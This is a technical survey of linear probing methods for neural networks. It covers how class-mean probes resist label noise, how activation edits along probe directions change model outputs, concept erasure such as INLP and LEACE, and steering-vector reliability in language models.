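The reported gains are mostly relative, which can make small improvements look large. MASC's accuracy was 160 percent higher than the MLP's on MNIST and 45 percent higher than AlexNet's on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 gain was a rise from 3.4 to 5.0 percent accuracy.

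MASC's best layer beat the network at every corruption degree from 20 to 80 percent, except for ResNet-18 at 20 percent, where MASC scored 67.1 percent and the network 67.4 percent. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at 20 percent corruption, MASC scored 38.0 percent, slightly more than the 36.8 percent of an AlexNet trained on clean labels.

At 100 percent corruption, the training labels carry no information about the true classes, so neither the network nor a probe built from those labels can be expected to beat chance. Probes built from the true labels still reached 95 percent accuracy for the MLP on MNIST, 69 percent for the CNN on Fashion-MNIST and 4 percent for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1 percent. So the activations of a network trained entirely on random labels can still separate the true classes, although finding that separation requires the true labels.

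These figures should also be compared with the networks' accuracy earlier in training. The MLP trained on MNIST with 80 percent corruption would have scored over 90 percent if training had stopped at the best epoch. In this example, MASC recovered most of the accuracy that the network had already reached and then lost.

### Other probes on the same networks

Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried logistic regression, LDA, nearest class mean, a vote among the five nearest training activations, and quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which is like LDA but gives each class its own covariance. Their accuracy was broadly comparable to MASC's, and no probe was consistently best.

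MASC beat logistic regression and nearest class mean on most layers of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 and the MLP trained on MNIST at 20 and 40 percent corruption. In the CNNs, nearest class mean was usually the best of the three and logistic regression was usually the worst.

Their nearest-class-mean probe uses cosine similarity instead of distance, so it is almost the same as VeLPIC when the class vectors follow the class means.

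In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) had already found that a geometry-based probe could beat a network trained on noisy labels. They replaced the trained network's output layer with LDA, using the noisy labels to compute the means and covariance. On CIFAR-10 with 60 percent of the labels wrong, LDA on the last hidden layer raised test accuracy from 55.4 to 60.1 percent for a DenseNet and from 40.0 to 42.8 percent for a ResNet.

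These gains are modest, but Lee and colleagues increased them in two ways. They noticed that mislabelled images tended to lie outside the main cluster for their label, so for each label they searched for a compact subset of just over half the activations and recomputed the means and covariance from it. This raised accuracy to 67.7 percent for the DenseNet and 44.9 percent for the ResNet. Combining probes from several layers raised it further, to 75.5 and 54.6 percent.

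Plain class means did worse than LDA in their ResNet experiments but were often the best choice in Ketha and Ramaswamy's CNNs. Label noise alone therefore doesn't determine how much a probe should correct for covariance.

### Why averages resist label noise

A short calculation shows why probes built from mostly wrong labels can work at all. Suppose that the classes are the same size and that an activation does not depend on the label its image received. Among the examples labelled c, a share 1 − p kept their original label, and their average is the true class mean μ_c. The other examples received the label at random. They are a fair sample of the whole dataset, so their average is the overall mean μ_G. Together, the expected mean is

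(1 − p) μ_c + p μ_G

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we subtract one mean from another:

expected difference between classes a and b = (1 − p)(μ_a − μ_b)

The means move closer together, but the direction from one to the other stays the same. In the worked example with eight statements, the class means were (2, 2) and (7, 2), and the overall mean was (4.5, 2). With 80 percent corruption, the expected means are (4, 2) and (5, 2). Their difference shrinks from (5, 0) to (1, 0), but their midpoint stays at (4.5, 2), so the difference-of-means probe would classify every statement as before.

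With more than two classes, the constants can change. Let v_c = μ_c − μ_G be the centred mean of class c. Dropping terms that are the same for every class, the nearest-class-mean score becomes

score_c = v_c·(x − μ_G) − ½(1 − p)|v_c|²

Noise shrinks the last term, and this favours classes whose means are far from the centre. If all the centred means have the same length, as in neural collapse, the term is the same for every class, so shrinking it changes no decisions.

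Label noise also leaves the covariance-corrected direction unchanged, at least with two classes. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows this for least squares, which gives the LDA direction. The least-squares weights depend on the second-moment matrix of all the activations, which does not involve the labels, and on the average of label times activation, which noise multiplies by 1 − p. The weights therefore shrink without changing direction, with or without a ridge penalty.

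Unequal class sizes cause more trouble. Every class receives about the same number of random labels, so a small class has a larger share of wrong ones. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved that LDA typically fails to converge to the best classifier under label noise unless the classes are equally common. With two classes and equal noise in both, the LDA direction is still correct, so the error comes from the constant term. MNIST's classes are nearly equal in size and CIFAR's are exactly equal, so Ketha and Ramaswamy's datasets are a favourable case.

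Noise also makes the means harder to estimate. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − p, but the random error in each mean does not. Estimating the gap with the same relative precision takes at least 1/(1 − p)² times as many examples, or 25 times as many at 80 percent corruption. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so at that level the noisy means are about as precise as means from 240 correctly labelled images. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500 images per class, equivalent to 20 correctly labelled ones. This may help explain why MASC recovered so little from AlexNet at 80 percent corruption.

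For MASC and VeLPIC, the calculation applies to the matrix that PCA uses. If S_c is the average of xxᵀ over class c and S_G is its average over all the data, the corrupted labels give

(1 − p) S_c + p S_G

As p rises, every class's matrix contains more shared variation. A MASC subspace that explains 99 percent of the variance then includes many directions that belong to other classes. Smaller subspaces avoid some of these directions. When Ketha and Ramaswamy lowered the threshold to 75, 50 or 25 percent, or kept a single component, MASC often improved on the MLP for MNIST and the CNN for Fashion-MNIST. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the 99 percent threshold worked better at 20 and 40 percent corruption.

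### When activations depend on the wrong label

The calculation assumes that activations do not depend on the assigned labels, which is true if the network never saw the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this case by training networks on clean labels and corrupting the labels only when they built the probe. MASC's test accuracy often approached the network's own and sometimes exceeded it. They found this surprising, but the calculation would lead us to expect it for a probe based on class statistics.

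The assumption fails for a network that has memorised wrong labels. To output a wrong label for a training image, the network must give that image a final activation that differs from those of typical images in its true class.

Suppose memorisation adds a vector m_c to every training activation labelled c. The expected difference between two means becomes

(1 − p)(μ_a − μ_b) + (m_a − m_b)

Corruption shrinks the first term but not the second. For the eight statements, suppose memorisation adds (0, 0.5) to activations labelled true and (0, −0.5) to those labelled false. When corruption is close to zero, the difference is (5, 1), only 11 degrees from the original direction, and the probe classifies all eight statements correctly. At 80 percent corruption, the difference is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away, and the probe classifies only four correctly. Memorisation is not always harmful, because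 m_a − m_b could point in the same direction as μ_a − μ_b.

Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiments show this dependence. They used MASC's best layer to relabel the training images, hoping to correct the wrong labels. For the MLP on MNIST, it corrected 78 percent of them at 20 percent corruption but only 8 percent at 80 percent corruption. Yet at 80 percent corruption, MASC classified over 80 percent of the test images correctly. The network had never learned a wrong label for the test images, so their activations could still reflect their true classes.

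MASC's failure to correct wrong labels in the MLP trained on them must come mainly from what the network had memorised, rather than from MASC memorising the labels itself. On the MLP trained on clean MNIST labels, MASC built from 80 percent corrupted labels could not fit the wrong ones. It matched about 29 percent of the corrupted set, a relative increase of only 3 percent over the network, and about 28 percent of that set was still correctly labelled.

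The same check gives the opposite result for the MLP on CIFAR-10. MASC matched nearly all of the corrupted labels even though that network had trained on clean ones. MASC's subspaces had enough dimensions to fit the corrupted labels without the network having learned them.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also continued training the networks for up to 30 epochs on the labels MASC had assigned. Test accuracy improved for the CNNs and for the MLP on MNIST, sometimes greatly. The gains were small for the MLP on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where relabelling had corrected almost none of the wrong labels. The retrained networks generally did no better than the MASC probes that had relabelled their data.

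### Three probes over the course of training

In their second paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy followed seven of the eight combinations through training, leaving out AlexNet on CIFAR-100. They built new probes at regular intervals, starting before the first epoch.

A network trained on partly wrong labels usually gets better at classifying test images for a few epochs and then gets worse as it memorises. In most of the networks, MASC's accuracy rose along with the network's. After the peak, MASC's accuracy on the best layers fell less than the network's and levelled off higher.

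MASC's results could have been due to its quadratic form, so the experiment was repeated with VeLPIC, which is linear. VeLPIC often did better than MASC, especially at high degrees of label corruption. In the CNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, MASC worked well only on the early layers, while VeLPIC also worked well on the later ones. Much of the latent generalization is therefore linearly decodable.

ResNet-18 was the main exception. MASC had its best results on two early layers, each with 16,384 numbers. VeLPIC did much worse on those layers, and logistic regression did worse still at high corruption degrees. The information may not be linearly decodable, or another linear probe might find it.

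Logistic regression behaved differently from the geometry-based probes. In most networks, its accuracy on at least one or two layers fell with the network's own accuracy after the early peak. Late in training at high corruption degrees, VeLPIC was more accurate than logistic regression almost everywhere. The comparison with MASC was more mixed. In the MLPs, for instance, logistic regression was more accurate on the early layers and MASC on the later ones.

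The decline in the last hidden layer happens because a logistic regression probe there has the same form as the network's output layer and minimises the same loss on the same labels. The output layer's weights already fit nearly all the wrong labels, so a probe trained for long enough can reach similar weights.

Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it tries to fit the corrupted labels, whereas MASC and VeLPIC do not optimise training accuracy. But least squares also fits the corrupted labels, and the corruption doesn't change its expected direction if the activations don't depend on those labels. The type of loss also matters, because logistic regression gives nearly full influence to examples far on the wrong side of the boundary. Mislabelled examples often fall there, so they can have a large effect on the weights.

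Van Rooyen and colleagues discuss an extreme case, constructed by Long and Servedio in 2010, in which a line through the origin can classify a few points perfectly. If the labels have any chance of being flipped, logistic regression without a constant term does no better than guessing. Other common losses fail in the same way. In a simulation of a similar case with 40 percent of labels flipped, a support vector machine had an average error of 42 percent, while a probe based on class means made no errors.

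A strong enough ridge penalty also provably removes the problem, because it pushes the trained probe towards the difference of means. The class-mean probe resists noise but can be less accurate when the labels are clean. On one of the real datasets, its error was then 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for the support vector machine.

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained every logistic regression probe for 20 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. They do not report trying different ridge penalties or stopping times. VeLPIC beat these probes, but strongly penalised logistic regression might have matched it.

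### What Alain and Bengio called meaningless

Both papers present their results as surprising because Alain and Bengio wrote that in a certain situation "the probe measurements would be entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy take this situation to be a network that has memorised random labels, and they say that Alain and Bengio deliberately avoided probing such networks.

The remark comes at the end of a passage about layers with millions of features. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many features might overfit. They then mention the finding that very large models can fit random labels on ImageNet, say they want to avoid "that situation", and recommend using fewer features.

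This advice makes sense only if they were worried about the probe. Giving a probe fewer features can stop it from fitting arbitrary labels, but it doesn't change a network that has already memorised them. Ketha and Ramaswamy's reading is understandable, because the sentence before the remark is about large models, which makes the wording ambiguous. Still, the passage isn't a prediction that probes on a memorising network would fail.

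Ketha and Ramaswamy's own results support the narrower warning. MASC could fit almost all the corrupted CIFAR-10 labels on a network that had not been trained on them, so its training accuracy was not evidence of what that network had learned. Its accuracy on test images with true labels was still informative, and Ketha and Ramaswamy used it to measure latent generalization.

### Putting the class vectors into the network

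Ketha and Ramaswamy also computed class vectors from the last hidden layer, using the corrupted labels. Because VeLPIC has the same form as a network's output layer, they could replace the output weights with these vectors and set all the constants to zero. The network then made exactly the same predictions as VeLPIC on that layer.

In most cases, making this edit in the later part of training improved test accuracy without further training. For several networks, accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell to roughly the share of those labels that were correct. This would be expected if the edited networks gave most training images their true labels.

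The replacement did not work well for ResNet-18. It lowered test accuracy at low corruption degrees because no probe on the later layers did better than the network. The method can transfer only what VeLPIC extracts from the last hidden layer, and ResNet-18's best MASC results came from early layers.

Ketha and Ramaswamy conclude that the network could have reached this accuracy using only the labels it was given. Replacing the output weights shows that a different output layer would have been enough to reach it. But this adds little to the probe result, since any linear probe on the last hidden layer can replace the output weights in the same way. It also doesn't show that the original network used the information.

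Other work also suggests that most memorisation happens in the later layers. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) found that memorisation barely affects early layers, and predicted that resetting the last few layers to their weights from an earlier epoch can restore accuracy on new images. In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta and colleagues (2026) joined layers from networks trained with and without label noise. The combined network could not memorise perfectly if its deeper layers came from training without noise, even when its early layers came from training with noise.

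Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried replacing the weights during training. They trained each network for 40 epochs, inserted the class vectors, and then trained it on the corrupted labels for another 60. Test accuracy usually jumped and then declined, though often less than it would have without the replacement.

The long-term effect varied. The CNNs for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the improvement at low and moderate corruption degrees. The CNN for CIFAR-10 soon returned to about the accuracy it would have had without the edit, and the MLP for CIFAR-10 ended up worse at 80 percent corruption. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance. Applying VeLPIC to a well-chosen layer of the unedited network usually gave higher accuracy than any of the edited networks.

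### How much of the accuracy comes from training

Some of the latent generalization existed before training. A network with random weights classifies at chance level, but MASC on its activations did much better than chance, and often better than the fully trained network when at least 40 percent of the training labels were corrupted.

In most cases, MASC scored higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, so training on noisy labels had improved the activations. But for the MLP on MNIST at 80 percent corruption, the first row of the table, MASC scored 83.4 percent after training and even higher before it. The 83.4 percent score shows that the trained MLP kept information about the true classes, but it is not evidence that training made that information easier to extract with MASC.

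The ResNet-18 results raise a similar doubt. At high corruption degrees, MASC on the early layers was more accurate before training than the network was at its best epoch. On the first of these layers, MASC's accuracy barely changed during training. Much of the accuracy on that layer may come from applying a quadratic probe to a high-dimensional random transformation of the image.

VeLPIC gives stronger evidence than MASC that training helped. The second paper compares the best layer before and after training. VeLPIC did better after training in every case except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80 percent corruption, while MASC had four exceptions.

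The choice of layer may also bias the main results, because Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the layer with the highest test accuracy and reported that same accuracy. Picking the best of at most nine layers on about 10,000 test images could inflate a result slightly, but it can't explain a gap of 50 percentage points. It matters more for very small gains, such as the 0.1 points for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet.

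It also means that they needed true labels to find the best layer, although held-out images with noisy labels would have been enough. If a probe's true accuracy is A and there are K classes, its expected accuracy on noisy labels is

(1 − p)A + p/K

At 80 percent corruption with ten classes, true accuracies of 83 and 32 percent become about 25 and 14 percent when measured against the noisy labels. The gap is smaller, but the order is the same. The images must be ones the network did not train on, since it may have memorised the labels of its training images. Lee and colleagues used this approach to choose the weights for combining layers, with 1,000 noisily labelled validation images.

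Ketha and Ramaswamy tested only image classifiers, none of them transformers. Lee and colleagues tested text, using small networks with two fully connected layers. On a part-of-speech tagging task for tweets, with 60 percent of the training labels wrong, their combined LDA probe raised test accuracy from 50.8 to 73.7 percent.

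## Which probe directions change the network's output

To test whether a probe's direction affects the network's output, researchers shift an activation along that direction while the network runs and measure how the output changes. In one experiment on LLaMA-2, the directions of probes with similar accuracy had very different effects on the output. Regularisation may explain part of the difference.

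### Adding a direction or swapping a component

The simplest edit adds a vector θ to the activation x:

x′ = x + θ

The later layers then continue from x′ instead of x.

Another edit uses two inputs, called the base and the source. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces the base activation's component along v with the source's:

x′ = x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base) v

Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

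The size of an edit matters as well as its direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that, by that probe's own score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. If the probe has weights w and the class means differ by δ, this gives

θ = (w·δ / |w|²) w

In the earlier example with eight statements, δ is (5, 0). For the difference-of-means probe, θ is δ itself, so the false statement at (3, 4) moves to (8, 4), which is the activation of a true statement. The maximum-margin direction is (1, −1), which gives θ = (2.5, −2.5) and moves the same statement to (5.5, 1.5). That point is on the edge of the true cluster, but the second edit has changed something besides truth, because it moved the statement from the upper end of the false cluster to the lower end of the true one.

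The second edit is also shorter, at 3.5 instead of 5. In general, this scaling multiplies the length of δ by the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and δ. If the probe is 60 degrees from the difference of means, the edit is half as long, which could weaken the edit's effect.

### The LLaMA-2 experiment

Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether such edits could make LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. They fitted probes on one set of statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and tested the edits on claims about Spanish words. Each prompt gave two claims labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for the model to judge. They edited the activations at the end of the third claim, in the layers where their earlier swaps had changed the model's answer.

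For each claim, they subtracted the model's probability of answering FALSE from its probability of answering TRUE. Write D for the average of this difference. The normalised indirect effect of an edit on false claims is

(D for edited false claims − D for false claims) / (D for true claims − D for false claims)

For example, suppose D is 0.7 for true claims and −0.5 for false ones. If the edit raises D for false claims to 0.4, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means that the edit left D unchanged, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled false claims as true with the same confidence as true ones. For edits meant to make the model label true claims as false, the formula swaps the two classes.

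Each cell below gives the effect for false to true, then for true to false.

| Probe fitted on | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
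| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression in every row. In the 70-billion-parameter model, there was almost no gap for the probes fitted on truth, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on cities when the two effects are averaged. The probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish claims, so accuracy did not predict these differences.

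Training data that made a probe more accurate could also reduce its effect on the model's output. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish claims but reduced the effect of the difference of means in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

The last row is also surprising. Those probes learned to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims, and on some datasets they were worse than chance at identifying truth. Yet the difference of means had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish claims. The edit may have changed how plausible a claim seemed rather than whether the model treated it as true. The same could partly apply to the cities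 probes, since truth and probability are also correlated in that dataset.

### Accurate regression probes with no effect

Emneby and colleagues tested how a ridge penalty changes a probe's effect on the network's output. Without the penalty, their probes can put large weights on directions with very little variance. Such a probe may point mostly along directions that don't affect the output.

For the birth-year probes in Llama-2-7B, each prompt ended in "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. The intervention swapped the activation's component along each probe's direction between two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, to test whether the prediction moved to the source person's decade. The intervention loss is the average squared error in decades.

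The comparison method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent directly on the results of the swaps. The probe error below is measured on the fitting data, where the birth years have variance 1.

| Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
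| Ridge regression, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest error, but intervening along its direction had no useful effect: the loss was 13.7, the same as without any intervention. Ridge regression roughly halved the loss, although its typical error was still about 2.7 decades. DAS had the lowest intervention loss, but a linear readout of its direction explained only about 31 percent of the variance in birth year.

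Part of the difference comes from the size of the swaps. A swap can move an activation along a direction only as far as people naturally differ along it. The variances in the table imply that the typical swap is about 13 times larger for the ridge direction than for the unpenalised one. The test therefore shows that natural variation along the unpenalised direction has little effect, but it doesn't measure the effect of a much larger edit.

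Emneby and colleagues also checked whether the unpenalised probe contained a useful direction among the noise. They used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 principal directions with the largest weights, which held 34.8 percent of the probe's squared weight, and found none that affected the predicted decade.

Testing the probes on new examples would have revealed the problem. With a fifth of the data held out, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.05 on its training examples and 0.38 on the held-out examples, while the ridge probe's error was 0.27 and 0.28, respectively.

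Emneby and colleagues' second experiment shows that this check can fail. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers per activation, on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each hidden state. They could calculate both these probabilities and the correct output for any edit exactly.

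The unpenalised probe predicted the hidden-state probabilities almost perfectly. On held-out sequences, its error was still about a tenth of the ridge probe's. But editing along its directions barely changed the output. Its intervention loss was 0.214, compared with 0.00195 for ridge regression and 0.00188 for DAS. A single principal direction held 91.5 percent of the probe's squared weight, and the variance along that direction was about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.

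In Llama-2-7B, the top principal direction had about 6,700 times the variance of the chosen ridge direction, and the two had little overlap. Ridge regression therefore didn't succeed simply by choosing directions with high variance.

The ridge results have an advantage over an ordinary probe, because Emneby and colleagues chose λ by the intervention loss of the resulting probe. But they chose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted to predict the target, so the choice can't explain how one of them came so close to the DAS direction.

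### What this implies for class means

With two classes, a very large ridge penalty turns the probe into the difference of class means. Computing this difference never involves dividing by a small variance, so it avoids the problem that made unpenalised regression ineffective. Any strongly regularised probe may therefore share part of the advantage that class means had in LLaMA-2-13B.

This is a hypothesis, because Emneby and colleagues did not test classes or logistic regression. As a next step, they suggest using interventions to choose the penalty for logistic probes. If logistic regression with a penalty chosen this way matched the difference of means on Marks and Tegmark's task, the choice of penalty would matter more than whether the weights are fitted or computed.

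The same results suggest that class means may not be the best choice. In both experiments, the intervention loss fell as λ grew and then rose again, so an intermediate penalty worked best. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction also turned away from the DAS direction once λ was too large. For a two-class property with the same pattern, the difference of means would be over-regularised.

### Reading a feature and writing it

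Regularisation is only part of the explanation. The best direction for detecting a feature can also differ from the one along which the feature moves the activation, as in the truth and length example. Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they interpreted classifiers of brain recordings.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, although it records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate the source of the signal could therefore cut in the wrong place.

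Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the way the signal appears in the sensors an activation pattern. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The filter can be used to read the signal from a recording, but changing the signal requires adding a multiple of the pattern. Adding the filter would raise the first sensor's reading and lower the second's, which a real signal never does.

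They also showed how to convert a filter into a pattern. *An Examination of Task-Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula as

a = Σ_X w

where Σ_X is the covariance of all the data, including the gap between the classes. For LDA, this conversion gives the difference of means exactly. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the LDA weights are proportional to (1, 2). Multiplying by the covariance turns them back into a multiple of (1, 0).

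The conversion also gives the difference of means for an unpenalised least-squares probe with two classes, however noisy its weights are. Such a probe satisfies

Σ_X w = covariance between the activations and the labels

and with two classes, the right-hand side is proportional to δ. A probe with almost no effect on the output can therefore become a useful direction after one matrix multiplication. Other trained probes need not convert exactly. For the eight statements, the conversion turns the maximum-margin direction from 45 degrees away from δ to about 4 degrees.

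### Why the difference of means is a safe direction to add

Suppose later layers detect the feature with their own linear score, β·x plus a constant. Adding a vector u to x changes that score by β·u, so the most effective edit of a given length points along β. But a researcher usually doesn't know β, and the network may use a slightly different concept from the one in the labels.

EleutherAI proved that the difference of means, δ, is the best choice in the worst case. The proof assumes that the network's score predicts the labels better than a constant would, under a common type of loss. Any such score must be higher on average for the positive class, so β·δ is positive and adding δ always moves the score in the intended direction. For any other direction u, some β satisfies the assumption but makes β·u negative, so adding u would lower the score.

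In the example with eight statements, suppose the network's weights are β = (1, 2). Adding δ = (5, 0) raises the network's score by 5. Adding the maximum-margin direction, (1, −1), lowers the score by 1, even though a probe with that direction classifies all eight statements correctly.

This guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size, which could be tiny. It also applies only if the later layers use a linear score.

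### Removing a concept

Researchers can also delete the information that a probe found and see whether the network's performance drops. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test for language models. Barez and colleagues contrast deletion, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the information, with swapping activations, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

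The original method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats until new probes can no longer predict the class. This can take many rounds, because deleting a trained probe's direction usually doesn't remove all of the difference between the class means.

A more direct method is to make the class means equal, since no linear probe can then beat a constant prediction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the formula that does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations. With two classes, it simplifies to

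x′ = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·δ)] δ

where w is the LDA direction and m is the mean of all the activations. The formula reads the concept with LDA and removes it along the difference of means, so it uses both of the directions that Haufe and colleagues distinguished.

For the eight statements, w is (1, −0.8) and m is (4.5, 2). LEACE moves both the false statement at (3, 4) and the true one at (8, 4) to (6.1, 4). Setting the first number to its average would move both to (4.5, 4). LEACE keeps more of the tendency for the two numbers to rise together, and its average squared change is 7.15, compared with 8.75 for setting the first number to its average.

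Belrose and colleagues repeated an amnesic probing experiment on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They removed information about 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time. LEACE had to remove only 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

The two methods led to different conclusions about where BERT used part-of-speech information. INLP damaged predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Because INLP removed so many dimensions, its effect may come from losing other information. Linear probes for parts of speech work best in earlier layers, so probe accuracy did not peak at the layer where removal mattered most.

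*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the differences between class means without correcting for covariance. In two of its three tests, removing random directions affected the model more than INLP did, so INLP's effect was not evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with LEACE or mean projection, which are both based on class means. The two gave very similar results, and the paper recommends trying mean projection first because it is faster.

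The covariance correction can matter more when researchers edit every layer. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information throughout several models and measured the loss in bits per byte. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a related method that ignores correlations between features. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on part-of-speech information, but a researcher using only the second method would have greatly overestimated how much.

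Making the class means equal does not remove all information about the class. *MANCE* (2026) points out that the classes' covariances can still differ. If one class clusters tightly around the shared mean and the other spreads widely, a non-linear probe can tell many examples apart by their distance from that mean, and the network's later layers could too.

Even a linear score can remain informative by some measures. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC may not fall to 0.5. Suppose every score in one class is 0 and the scores in the other are −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.25, or 0.75 with the sign reversed.

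### Removing the features that feed a probe

Another approach is to remove the parts of the network that contribute to a probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of Gemma-2-2B into many sparse features, each active on relatively few inputs. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a linear probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token.

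For toxicity, removing features that contributed only to the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token in any prompt. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed that token in every prompt and left the probe's score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing features that contributed only to the probe changed the next token in 25 percent of prompts.

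Palit and colleagues interpret this as evidence that detecting a concept and producing output use separate mechanisms. But the separation partly results from how they chose the first group of features, which they selected for being absent from the path to the next token. The features on both paths are a better test of whether the two processes overlap. Removing them changed the next token in 38 percent of toxicity prompts and 67 percent of truthfulness prompts, and reduced the probe scores. Toxicity may affect later words without affecting the next one.

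### Steering a model's behaviour

Steering means adding a direction to influence what a model writes. It is a harder test than Marks and Tegmark's because the model has to produce good text as well as switch between two answers.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering. In its steering test, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

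In the original results, the difference of means was better at both detection and steering than sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels to rebuild activations from a large set of features. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked better than either method. The only activation-editing method that competed with prompting and fine-tuning was a new one that learned its direction.

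Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. Their method also uses different weights to detect a feature and to steer with it. A sparse autoencoder detects features with one set of weights and rebuilds the activation from them with another. Citing Haufe and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen treat the second set as the features' directions and steer with it.

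They chose features by comparing when each one was active with the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. On several topics in Gemma-2-9B, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better.

Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting scores also rose with the new topic labels. Still, the results show that a ranking of steering methods can depend on how researchers choose the features and the steering strength. A comparison between the difference of means and a trained probe has this problem too if it uses one strength for both.

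### Behaviours that do not steer reliably

The difference of means doesn't always steer well either. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, which equals the difference between the two class means.

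Earlier work by Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors usually shift behaviour in the intended direction on average, but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Some behaviours hardly respond. Increasing the steering strength is not a simple fix because it can make the text worse.

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be, and a researcher can check both before steering. The first is whether the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. If two pairs differ by (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with each of them, so it describes both poorly. The second is how well the two classes separate along the difference of means.

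These are correlations across behaviours, but they fit Braun's explanation that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. If a behaviour changes the activation differently in different contexts, neither class means nor logistic regression can capture it with one vector.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. A steering vector that works is therefore not necessarily the one direction the model uses for a behaviour.

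### Activations that never occur naturally

A large edit can push an activation to values that no real input produces. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning from Makelov and colleagues that such an edit can activate pathways the network does not normally use. The output then changes, but the change is weak evidence of how the network works on ordinary inputs.

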